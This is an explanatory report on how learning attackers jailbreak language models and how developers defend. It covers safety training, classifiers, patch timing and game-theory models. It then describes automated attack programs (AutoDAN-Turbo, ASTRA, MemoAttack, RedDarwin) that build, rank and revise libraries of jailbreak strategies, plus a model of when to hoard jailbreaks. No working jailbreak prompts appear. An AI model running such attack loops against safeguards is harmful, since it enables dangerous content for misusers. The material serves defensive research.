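# Attackers that learn across campaigns and the limits of one-time safety training

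## Safety training, jailbreaks and what an attacker can learn

A large language model writes text piece by piece, picking each piece using probabilities it computes from the text so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies run chat assistants and software agents on such models. A model that has learned from a large part of the public internet can also produce harmful material, such as working attack code or advice on growing a pathogen, so developers give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for such material. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. In a related attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page, and the instructions divert the model from the user's task.

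Static safety training is what a developer does before releasing a model and does not repeat while the model is in use. After release, some attackers start from scratch with every request, while others turn what worked into a general method and try it on new requests and new models. A campaign is a series of attacks by the same person or group with a common aim, target or period. An attacker that carries lessons from one campaign to the next can improve while the model stays the same.

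### How a model learns to refuse

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Safety training changes them in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and the answers they want, using refusals as the answers to harmful prompts. For each pair, the training program computes how probable the model makes the wanted answer, then adjusts the parameters to make it more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the next piece of the wanted answer and π is the probability that the model assigns to it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too often, cites a 2023 finding that refusal pairs need make up only about 5% of the training set to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

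The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *RISA* (2026) traces the method to systems that learned a scoring rule from people's choices between pairs of outputs. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, later combined this approach with supervised examples.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version used at OpenAI. The developers first give a reasoning model the written safety policy with each prompt and record its reasoning and answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The developers then train on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompts, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning stage, every answer gets a safety score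 s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. To illustrate with invented scores, a complete answer to a dangerous request might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0, while a curt refusal might get 0.2 and a refusal that suggests a safe alternative 0.6. Earlier OpenAI models were trained to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of the prompt, and Yuan and colleagues found that this approach failed when users concealed their intent.

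After training, the developer freezes the model's parameters and deploys it. A conversation gives the model new input but doesn't change its parameters, so a prompt that jailbreaks the model may well work again the next day. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) treat the deployed model as fixed for this reason. They write that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

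Retraining can also make a model less safe in some areas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, compares its largest member, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the earlier GPT-5.5. The share of safe answers to the most severe biology prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, while the share of harmless biology prompts that the model did not needlessly refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. A developer that changes a model's parameters to close one gap has to retest everything else.

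"Fixed" is a slight simplification, because a model under one name can change after launch. OpenAI notes that it keeps iterating on its models and compares new ones with recent snapshots of old ones. Each snapshot is still frozen while it runs, and the larger gains tend to come with a new model. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, refused 59% of requests. GPT-6 Astra, released that September with new robustness training, refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

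### The classifiers around the model

Developers surround a model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into harmless and suspect. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as it comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design from Anthropic, the exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt and so catches answers that look innocent by themselves. To save money, the finished system runs a very cheap check on all traffic and sends only the exchanges it flags to a more accurate and expensive one.

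Jailbreak test results depend on whether the test covers the model alone or the whole system. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluation on the model without the production classifiers, which it says make a jailbreak much harder. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

Classifiers are also much quicker to replace. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that within weeks the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. That August the company loosened its biology classifier by rewriting the rules behind it and retraining it over several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving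 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology questions then sent the user to a weaker model.

The separation is not complete, though, because some newer classifiers read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ between models. Developers also restrict who may use the riskiest capabilities and search past conversations for misuse. Anthropic counts both as further layers of defense, in addition to the classifiers and the model's own training.

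### Prompt, template, strategy

An attacker that has found a working jailbreak can save it at any of three levels. The most specific is the exact prompt, which is written for one goal. The next is the template, a text with a slot for any goal. Piet and colleagues split a malicious prompt into an exploit, the part that gets past the safety training, and a payload, the harmful request. JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks in 2023, published exploits with a marked place for users to fill in the payload.

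The highest level is the strategy, the general method without any particular wording or goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar formal distinction. It defines an attack instance as one transformation of a harmful prompt into a new prompt, and a jailbreaking method as a process that produces many such transformations. An attacker who has the method therefore loses very little when one instance stops working.

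A school excuse shows why a strategy is harder to block than a single prompt. A pupil's note says that the bus broke down on Tuesday, and the teacher extends the deadline. The note corresponds to the exact prompt, and the same note with blanks for the day and the assignment corresponds to the template. The strategy is to blame something that the teacher cannot check. If the teacher stops accepting that one note, the pupil changes the day. If the teacher rejects every story about buses, the pupil reports a power cut. To block the strategy, the teacher would have to demand proof for every excuse, which would also hurt pupils whose bus really did break down.

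Defenders of AI systems likewise find it harder to detect an attack strategy than a specific prompt. Checking requests against a stored copy of a known jailbreak prompt catches that prompt and almost never flags an honest request. A classifier meant to catch a strategy must recognise it in wordings nobody has written yet, and may also flag honest requests that share some of its features.

Tests of GPT-5.6 suggest how much the levels can differ in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of testing up to launch. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. However, its testers had help that an outside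 attacker would lack, including access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged.

### What makes an attacker a learning attacker

Four abilities separate an attacker that learns across campaigns from one that does not.

- It records: it stores its attempts with their results, including the failures and the model it tried them on.
- It abstracts: it strips the goal and the wording from a success and keeps the strategy.
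- It selects: faced with a new goal or model, it picks from the store the strategy most likely to work there.
- It revises: when a strategy stops working, it alters the entry, lowers its rank or drops it.

An attacker that learns across campaigns stores what it learns in a strategy library. If it records past attacks without abstracting general strategies from them, it has only old prompts, which one round of blocking can make useless. The attacker also has to revise the library, or it will become outdated as defences change.

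People can record and select prompts without a program. JailbreakChat's users did this as a group by voting prompts up or down, and the most popular appeared near the top of the page. OpenAI also hires outside firms for red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. It observes that many of these professional testers build up their knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next.

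The opposite case is an attacker that starts a new search for each goal, which can still be very capable. One well-known automated method runs hundreds of optimisation steps to find a string of characters that gets a model to comply with a single request, then starts over for the next request. An attacker can also learn during a search and retain nothing afterwards. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with attempts in which the attacking model could build on the target's earlier responses, and the second kind succeeded more often for the same number of queries. That result concerns revision within one task and doesn't show what carries over to the next. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which classifies published attacks by how they search, likewise separates attacks that build a prompt in a single pass from those that draw on a history or a pool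 of experience.

An attacker that remembers successful strategies can need far fewer attempts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fresh search succeeds on one attempt in a hundred and reusing a known strategy succeeds on one in five. An attacker with ten goals that starts a fresh search for each needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker that keeps the strategy needs about 100 for the first goal and 5 for each of the other nine, or 145 in all. Blocking the strategy after every success would bring the total back to about 1,000, but blocking only the successful prompts would leave it near 145.

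### Measuring attack and defence

Attack success rate normally means the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt within the allowed budget succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where ninety attempts raise the chance to about 60% even though no single attempt is more likely to succeed. The formula doesn't hold for an attacker that learns, because its p should rise over successive attempts. To show that it has learned, such an attacker must do better than plain repetition with the same number of attempts, and plain repetition can succeed often. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, fifty times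 each at a very random setting, at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests.

Studies measure jailbreak success in different ways. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides successful responses by all responses, so making more attempts does not by itself raise the rate. Results also depend on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The team read the final answers from one of the three target models and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

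Detectors such as the classifiers above make two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of attacks they miss, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs they wrongly flag. When attacks are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can make most alarms false. For example, if a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, a detector that misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will catch 950 attacks but also flag 9,990 harmless requests. Fewer than one alarm in eleven is genuine. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, which already limited where the company could use them. Their newer system flagged 0.05%, which would mean about 500 harmless requests a day in this example.

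Error rates also change over time under distribution shift, when the inputs a system receives no longer resemble those it was trained on. Piet and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts changes while the correct label for any given prompt stays the same. The detector may therefore receive attacks unlike any it has encountered before.

The last measure is patch time, the time from the first successful use of an attack to the deployment of a defence that stops it. Outsiders can seldom see the first use, so they often count from a public report and tend to underestimate patch time. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June after a US government order that followed the Amazon report, and restored it with the new classifier on 1 July. This took about three weeks, and nobody could use the model for most of that time. The UK institute's testers,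 who had an inside view of GPT-5.6, often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak. These figures come from different companies and conditions, so they do not establish whether attackers can reuse an attack faster than defenders can patch it.

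## Theory: models of attackers and defenders who answer each other

Whether attackers can reuse a strategy faster than defenders can block it depends on how each side responds to the other. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on other people's choices, can be used to analyze those responses. Its results hold only as far as its assumptions do, and its models usually rely on assumed attack rates and costs rather than measured ones. The models are most useful for showing which quantities affect the outcome and in which direction.

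### The spammer's cheapest disguise

Much of the early work concerned email. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier that labels messages and an adversary that rewrites spam to get it through. Filters at the time could become less effective soon after launch, and their operators rebuilt them by hand when spammers found new tricks. Existing methods for tracking gradual change in data did not solve the problem because they could not represent changes spammers made in response to the filter.

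The classifier gains from each correct label and loses from each wrong one, and it loses much more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through. Measuring a feature of a message may also reduce the classifier's payoff, though for email this reduction is almost zero. The adversary gains when a spam message gets through and loses something for every change it makes, for example one unit per added word. It will not make changes if their total loss exceeds the gain from delivering the message.

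The filter was naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that was then standard for spam. It gives each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, a score of log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | honest mail)]. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The amount above the threshold is the gap, and the adversary's cheapest evasion is the solution to a small optimisation problem:

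minimise Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (reduction in score) ≥ gap.

If a message is 3 points above the threshold and the best available words each lower its score by 1.5, the spammer adds two. If the cheapest disguise costs more than delivery would earn, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

The classifier can run the same calculation. For each message x′ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the adversary would have turned into x′:

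P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the adversary would turn into x′.

It then uses this probability in place of the old one. A message that only just passes the old filter because it contains two or three words typical of legitimate mail now looks suspicious, since a spammer would have produced such a message.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With no adversary, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164. The adversary-aware filter wrongly blocked at most one honest message, compared with two for the ordinary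 filter.

The experiment's assumptions explain why the recovery looks almost too good. Each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the filter's parameters but believes the filter is naive, and the filter's designers know every kind of change the spammer can make. The experiment therefore measures what a defender gains by anticipating the right strategy, but it doesn't test the filter against a strategy its designers failed to anticipate.

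In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that real attackers do not have perfect knowledge of a classifier. Attackers may still be able to learn what they need, however. Lowd and Meek gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted features) to attack it, and showed that the methods worked on spam data.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and the classifier's results kept swinging between two levels. The spammer added the words most typical of honest mail. After the filter's update, those words no longer helped because they had become common in spam, so the spammer dropped them. After the next update, they looked innocent again. A spammer who kept a record of the dropped words could have predicted this swing. Similarly, a defender who trains only on the latest attacks risks becoming vulnerable to old ones again.

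### When the defender has to move first

In the single-round spam experiment the classifier had the last move. Deployment usually runs the other way: the defender releases something, and attackers study it. Economists call a game in which one player commits and the other then replies a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the filter's owner the leader. The owner chooses the filter's parameters w. The senders see w and change their emails to minimise their own costs. The owner's best choice is the w that costs least after that reply:

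w* = the w that minimises cost(w, reply(w)).

If the senders have several equally good replies, the owner plans for the worst of them.

Brückner and Scheffer explain when other ways of setting up the game are a bad fit. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own move. A defender can rely on it if it is the only equilibrium, the attacker also plays it, and the attacker knows nothing about the filter beforehand. An attacker who can send test messages violates the last condition. A worst-case model assumes that the attacker wants to do the defender the most damage, but a fraudster wants money, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants.

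They trained filters on small samples of the oldest mail in four collections and tested them on later mail, which spanned several years in three of the collections. Their best leader model scored significantly higher than logistic regression, an ordinary statistical method, in 57 comparisons and lower in 5. Against a Nash model, it won only 16 comparisons and lost 14, so allowing for the sender's reply at all mattered more than getting the order of moves right. On the collection that covered only a few months, most methods did about equally well. The emails were old, and nobody had written them to beat these filters. The tests are therefore good evidence that the leader models coped better with years of change in the mail, but weaker evidence of how they would do against an attacker who studies the filter.

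Static safety training makes the developer a leader who moves once, while attackers can query the released model many times before they settle on a reply. In the spam game the leader can still do well, because it can calculate the reply in advance. A language model's developer cannot make that calculation, since nobody has a complete list of the ways to disguise a harmful request. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) makes this point about adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs), which requires the developer to know beforehand which changes attackers may make. The paper compares the outcome to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers discover new ones.

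The same order of moves occurs within a single conversation. Han and Zhu's *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats each answer from the model as a commitment that the attacker reads before writing the next prompt, and even a refusal can give the attacker useful information.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argued that no fixed set of guardrails can enforce a policy against every adversarial prompt. The argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that certain systems of rules always leave some statements they cannot prove. This kind of result shows that a gap exists, but not how long an attacker needs to find it. It also leaves open whether a defence that changes could do better. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved that a defender who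 keeps testing and repairing will eventually cover any particular attack, provided that testing always has a real chance of finding it, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. If there are infinitely many possible attacks, there can still be an uncovered one at every moment.

A defender who updates often enough can swap roles with the attacker. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) showed that the slower player ends up as the leader, regardless of who nominally goes first. If a provider leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers tailor their emails to that filter. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter the provider will train next. An AI developer may be in both positions at once, leading with safety training that changes slowly and following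 with classifiers it can replace within weeks. But the result requires a large difference in speed, and it describes where repeated play settles, whereas an attacker who needs a single success may get it before the next update.

### An illustration of patch speed and patch coverage

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much an attacker's memory can matter. New lines of attack arrive at random, at an average rate of L per month. Each works for an average of T months until the developer patches it. With probability r, the attacker then returns at once with a working variant, and the developer has to patch again.

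Each line then takes 1/(1 − r) patches on average to finish off and lasts T/(1 − r) months in total. The mean number of working lines at any moment is

m = LT / (1 − r).

If lines arrive and die independently, the number of working lines follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent random events. The chance that at least one line works is 1 − exp(−m). With one new line a month (L = 1), this gives:

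| Mean patch time T | Chance of return r | Mean number of working lines m | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Half a month | 0.8 | 2.5 | 92% |
| One day | 0.8 | 0.17 | 15% |
| Half a month | 0.2 | 0.63 | 46% |
| One day | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4% |

An attacker who never comes back with a variant has a way in 39% of the time, compared with 92% for one who comes back four times in five, even though the developer patches just as fast in both cases. The developer can lower the 92% to 15% by cutting the patch time to a day. It can instead write patches that cover the whole strategy, so that the attacker finds a variant only one time in five. This lowers the figure to 46% without faster patching, and reduces m as much as patching four times as fast would.

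With static safety training and no other defence, the developer makes no patches, so every line of attack stays open until the next model. If no line works at release, the chance that at least one works after t months is 1 − exp(−Lt). At one new line a month (L = 1), that chance is 63% after one month and 95% after three.

Coverage also saves work. At r = 0.8 the developer writes five patches for every line of attack, and at r = 0.2 only 1.25. Majumdar and Chavan work out a similar saving for a tester who draws attacks at random from a list of N. If each repair fixes only the attack drawn, fixing all of them takes about N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) draws. If the attacks fall into k equal families and each repair closes a whole family, k replaces N in the formula. For 1,000 attacks in ten families, fixing them one at a time takes about 7,500 draws, and fixing them by family takes about 29. The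 saving assumes that each repair covers the whole family, and neither calculation accounts for honest requests that a broad patch blocks.

Some models assume that attackers keep no knowledge when the defense changes. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* calculates how often a defender should rearrange the real and decoy machines in a network. In its model, each rearrangement resets the attacker's knowledge to its starting level, and the knowledge then grows again as 1 − e^(−κt), where κ is the attacker's learning rate. This reset corresponds to r = 0 in the patch example. An attacker with a strategy library keeps part of its knowledge through the change, so a schedule based on a full reset would be too optimistic.

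The percentages in the table also assume that attacks appear and disappear independently, but those that exploit the same weakness will tend to do so together. If the mean stays at 2.5 working lines but they come in groups of five that all stop working at the same time, the chance that at least one works drops from 92% to 39%, and an attacker that has one working line has all five in its group. A developer who relied on the average alone could not tell a system that nearly always has a few working lines from one that usually has none but sometimes has many.

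Patches depend on one another too, because the same people write them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws that wait in a queue for a patching team. In one example, new flaws arrive at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time and a patch takes one unit of work on average, but because of the queue the average flaw takes five units to go from discovery to repair. T therefore rises with the number of new attacks instead of staying at a value the developer chooses. Returning variants would lengthen the queue further.

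Some vulnerabilities also stay open far longer than most. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) lists this heavy-tailed persistence among the features of real systems. The formula for m still holds, because it uses only the mean lifetime, but a developer who estimates that mean from a handful of quick patches will probably set it too low.

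Constant rates are the less realistic assumption for an attacker that learns, because a growing library should raise L or r over time and a published jailbreak attracts other users. Cosandal and colleagues let the number of attackers on each flaw grow while the flaw stays open. In their model, the expected number of successful attacks per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's effective patching rate (its patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive).

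The example starts with growth of 0.15, discovery of 0.25 and effective patching of 0.20, which gives an expected 34 successful attacks per flaw. Doubling the capabilities of both sides improves patching to 1.20, but it also raises growth to 0.55, above discovery at 0.50, so the expected number of attacks becomes infinite. The infinity comes from rare flaws that stay open very long while attackers multiply without limit, and it disappears in a version where attackers lose interest. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that equal progress on both sides leaves the balance unchanged.

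The rate of attack may also fall when defence improves, since attackers can give up. Majumdar and Chavan have the attacker choose how hard to search after seeing how fast the defender discovers and repairs weaknesses. Searching stops being worthwhile when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v × s / c,

where v is what a working exploit earns per unit of time, s is how productive the search is and c is the cost of effort. A strategy library would raise s. An attacker ten times as productive would take ten times the product of the two defensive rates to deter.

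Faster repair has a limit in this model as well. In one numerical example with invented costs, attackers break in 58% of the time whether the defender can pay only for discovery or also for faster repair. With faster repair available, the average time the system spends compromised falls from 0.58 units to 0.25. This is a large gain against a harm that takes weeks of access, but it may be worth little against one that needs only a single answer from an AI model.

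### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

All these attackers strike as soon as they have something that works. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, gives a simple model of when they would do better to wait. The chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, because the developer improves its classifiers, someone else reports the jailbreak, or it fails on newer models. Meanwhile models become more capable and so more worth misusing. If capability doubles every τ months and each doubling adds one unit of value, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

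U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ).

The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on estimates by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Waiting is then better than immediate use only if the half-life h is more than about 3 months. With a half-life of 6 months, the best wait is about 4.4 months, which raises the attacker's expected value by 22% over immediate use. With a half-life of 12 months, the best wait is about 13 months and the gain is 90%.

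The weak point is that the essay gives no measurement of h. It cites an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years, but a jailbreak may last much less time because it has to keep working as developers retrain their models. The essay also acknowledges that misuse value may grow faster or slower than the linear growth it assumes.

The formula also counts only one use, as if the jailbreak had no value afterwards. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) had already built a model that allows for reuse. They distinguish a cyber weapon's stealth, the chance that it survives being used, from its persistence, the chance that it survives being left unused. Waiting is the better choice when stealth is low, persistence is high and a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

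In a worked example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, and using the weapon halves its chance of survival. With 10% persistence (the chance that an unused weapon survives to the next year), the owner should use it at once, whatever the roll. With 100% persistence, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. If the stakes never change, as for a thief who sells credit card numbers, the best policy is to start immediately and continue as long as possible.

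By this reasoning, an attacker with a large library of strategies has less reason to hoard them. If it can answer most patches with a new variant, it can use a strategy now and still benefit from it later. Attackers with one excellent method that they cannot vary have the most to gain from waiting.

Where attackers do hoard jailbreaks, they harm a defender who learns only from observed attacks, and faster patching does not help. The defender's training data contain only the attacks that attackers have chosen to use, so the safeguards look stronger than they are. Patch time is measured from first use, so it may be one day for a jailbreak that has existed for a year. As an invented example, suppose attackers find one jailbreak every four months, each with a 12-month half-life, and save each for 13 months. On average, they hold about 2.3 unused jailbreaks that still work, and none of them appears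 in the defender's logs. Attackers may use several at once when a more capable model is released.

Red teaming can find some saved jailbreaks before attackers use them. Majumdar and Chavan separate such testing from incident response partly because incident reports arrive only after the harm. A developer can also make saved jailbreaks useless without ever seeing them, by changing its models and classifiers often enough to shorten their half-life, h. Under the formula, an attacker does best to use a jailbreak immediately if h is below about three months, which gives the defender a chance to observe it.

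## Experiments on attackers that keep a library of strategies

The calculations above used invented values for how much a strategy library speeds up an attacker's search and how often an attacker comes back with a working variant after a patch. Since 2024, several research groups have built attacking programs that keep such libraries, and they have measured the speedup fairly directly. They have hardly measured how often attackers succeed again after a patch, because the models they attacked did not change during the experiments.

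### How AutoDAN-Turbo learns a strategy

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) described a learning loop that later programs adapted. The loop uses four language models: an attacker writes prompts, a target answers them, a scorer rates how far each answer fulfils the harmful request, and a summariser tries to identify why one prompt does better than another. The program needs only the target's answers, not access to its parameters.

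In a warm-up on 50 harmful requests, the attacker tries any prompt it can come up with, and the program logs each prompt with its answer and score. The program then draws two records for the same request at random. If the second has the higher score, the summariser compares the two prompts and writes up the difference as a strategy, on the assumption that this difference raised the score. Each strategy has a name, a short definition and an example. The program also gives the summariser the existing list so that it doesn't add the same strategy twice.

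The program files the strategy under the target's answer to the weaker prompt, because the same change may help again if another request draws a similar answer. To compare answers, the program turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It stores the embedding with the gain in score.

For a new request, the attacker makes its first attempt without a strategy from the library. The program embeds the target's answer, finds the stored entries with the most similar answers, and ranks them by how much they raised the score in the past. Suppose the four closest entries raised it by 1, 3, 4 and 6 points, and the program keeps the best two. Because the top gain is above 5, the attacker uses that strategy alone. If the top gain were between 2 and 5, the attacker would get several strategies to combine, and if it were below 2,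 the program would list them as approaches to avoid. Whenever an attempt scores higher than the previous one, the summariser can add a strategy to the library.

Liu and colleagues ran five passes over HarmBench, a standard list of 400 harmful requests. Among other comparisons, they compared AutoDAN-Turbo with TAP, a method that refines prompts in a branching search and keeps nothing from one request to the next. Against Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 11.3% of requests and TAP on 9.3% when each had 10 queries per request. With 25 queries, the rates were 46.0% and 24.4%. TAP then stopped improving, while AutoDAN-Turbo reached 63.8% at 125 queries.

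With the finished library, AutoDAN-Turbo needed 6.7 queries per success on average across eight targets. TAP and PAIR, a similar method without a library, needed about 52. The 6.7 figure excludes the queries used for learning, up to 50,000 per target. A library helped little when the attacker found few successes to learn from. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2 and 1.6% of requests to Claude 2.1.

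### What later programs changed

Much of that learning went into finding methods that people might already have published. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a software agent that reads recent research papers, picks promising attacks and writes code for them. If a new attack succeeds on fewer than 30% of a small trial set, the agent reworks it before adding it to the library. A memory then tracks the success rate and cost of each attack and combination of attacks.

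Zhou and colleagues counted 82 model calls for this preparation, against 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. Their program succeeded more often than AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama 3.1 70B (82% to 67%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28% to 2%), but less often on GPT-4o (69% to 76%). The 82 calls do not include the work of the researchers who invented the attacks, but attackers don't have to repeat that work, because they can add jailbreaks that others have published to their own libraries.

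AutoDAN-Turbo learns from improvements and discards most of what it could learn from failures. *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, also keeps failures, in a library with three tiers. A judge model scores every answer from 1 to 10. A strategy whose answer scores 10 goes in the effective tier, with instructions for reuse. One that scores above 5 but below 10 goes in the promising tier, with notes on what held it back, and anything lower goes in the ineffective tier, with an explanation of the failure. ASTRA files each strategy under the harmful request instead of the target's answer, so it can use the library from the first attempt. For a new request, it retrieves the three closest entries from each tier.

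The library started empty, and ASTRA could make up to 10 queries per request. Across eight target models, it succeeded on an average of 80.6% of the HarmBench requests and needed 2.4 queries per success. It succeeded on 98.5% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 36.0% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the best of six rival methods succeeded on 26.3%. On the small Llama 3 8B, a rival without a library succeeded more often than ASTRA, at 68.0% compared with 54.5%.

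As a library grows, the attacker has to choose between strategies that have worked before and strategies it has hardly tried. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, handle this choice with a statistical method called Thompson sampling. Their program, MemoAttack, describes what it knows about a strategy's success rate θ with a Beta distribution. For a new strategy that has since had s successes and f failures, this is

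θ ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

Each strategy's distribution narrows as the program gets more results. The program draws one random number from each distribution and favours the strategies with the highest draws.

Suppose strategy A has worked in 7 of 10 attempts and strategy B is new. A's distribution has a mean of 8/12, or 0.67. B's is flat, so any rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. B's draw beats A's one time in three, so B gets regular trials. If B then fails five times in a row, its mean falls to 1/7 and its draw beats A's less than 1% of the time. Now suppose that a patch stops A from working. Ten straight failures lower A's mean to 8/22, or 0.36, and a new strategy's draw then beats A's 64% of the time. The program therefore shifts away from A without any input about the patch, although A's earlier successes delay the shift.

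MemoAttack keeps two such estimates for each strategy, one for making progress and one for full success, and weights them 0.55 and 0.45. Some strategies get past the refusal without producing the harmful answer, and others help only once the target has begun to comply. MemoAttack also adds a bonus for how well a strategy fits the current request and for its recent results.

The program keeps a new strategy on probation until it has shown some progress. If a strategy becomes less effective, the program retires it but still tries it occasionally, and revives it if it works again. It permanently removes a strategy only after repeated failures.

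AutoDAN-Turbo, ASTRA and MemoAttack store strategies as written advice, while AutoRedTeamer stores attacks as code. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also stores attacks as code and keeps rewriting them. Ma, Wu and colleagues turned 47 published jailbreak methods into code with a common format and gave it to an AI coding agent. The agent reads the full record of an attack's attempts, changes the code, runs it again and keeps the new version only if it does better than the old one. It can also combine two attacks or write a new one. Because the agent edits the whole procedure, it can change how an attack searches or carries on a conversation, steps that written advice may leave unspecified.

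Like ASTRA, RedDarwin learns from its failures. The agent rejected a combined attack that succeeded on 36.5% of goals, but kept a record of it and later reused part of it in an attack that succeeded on every development goal and model. Developing an attack took about seven hours on average, including pauses. OpenAI's GPT-Red, by contrast, stores what it learns in the attacking model's parameters.

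### How much the memory contributes

Researchers can separate the effect of learning from that of a strong attacking model or a large budget by removing one part of a program and running the rest under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran this test with 150 goals on Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model, and Liu and colleagues ran it for ASTRA on five of their targets.

| Program | What the researchers removed | Success rate | Attempts per success |
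|---|---|---|---|
| MemoAttack | Nothing | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| MemoAttack | The memory | 72.0% | 25.4 |
| MemoAttack | Informed choice (it picks strategies at random) | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| MemoAttack | Retiring and reviving strategies | 82.0% | 21.2 |
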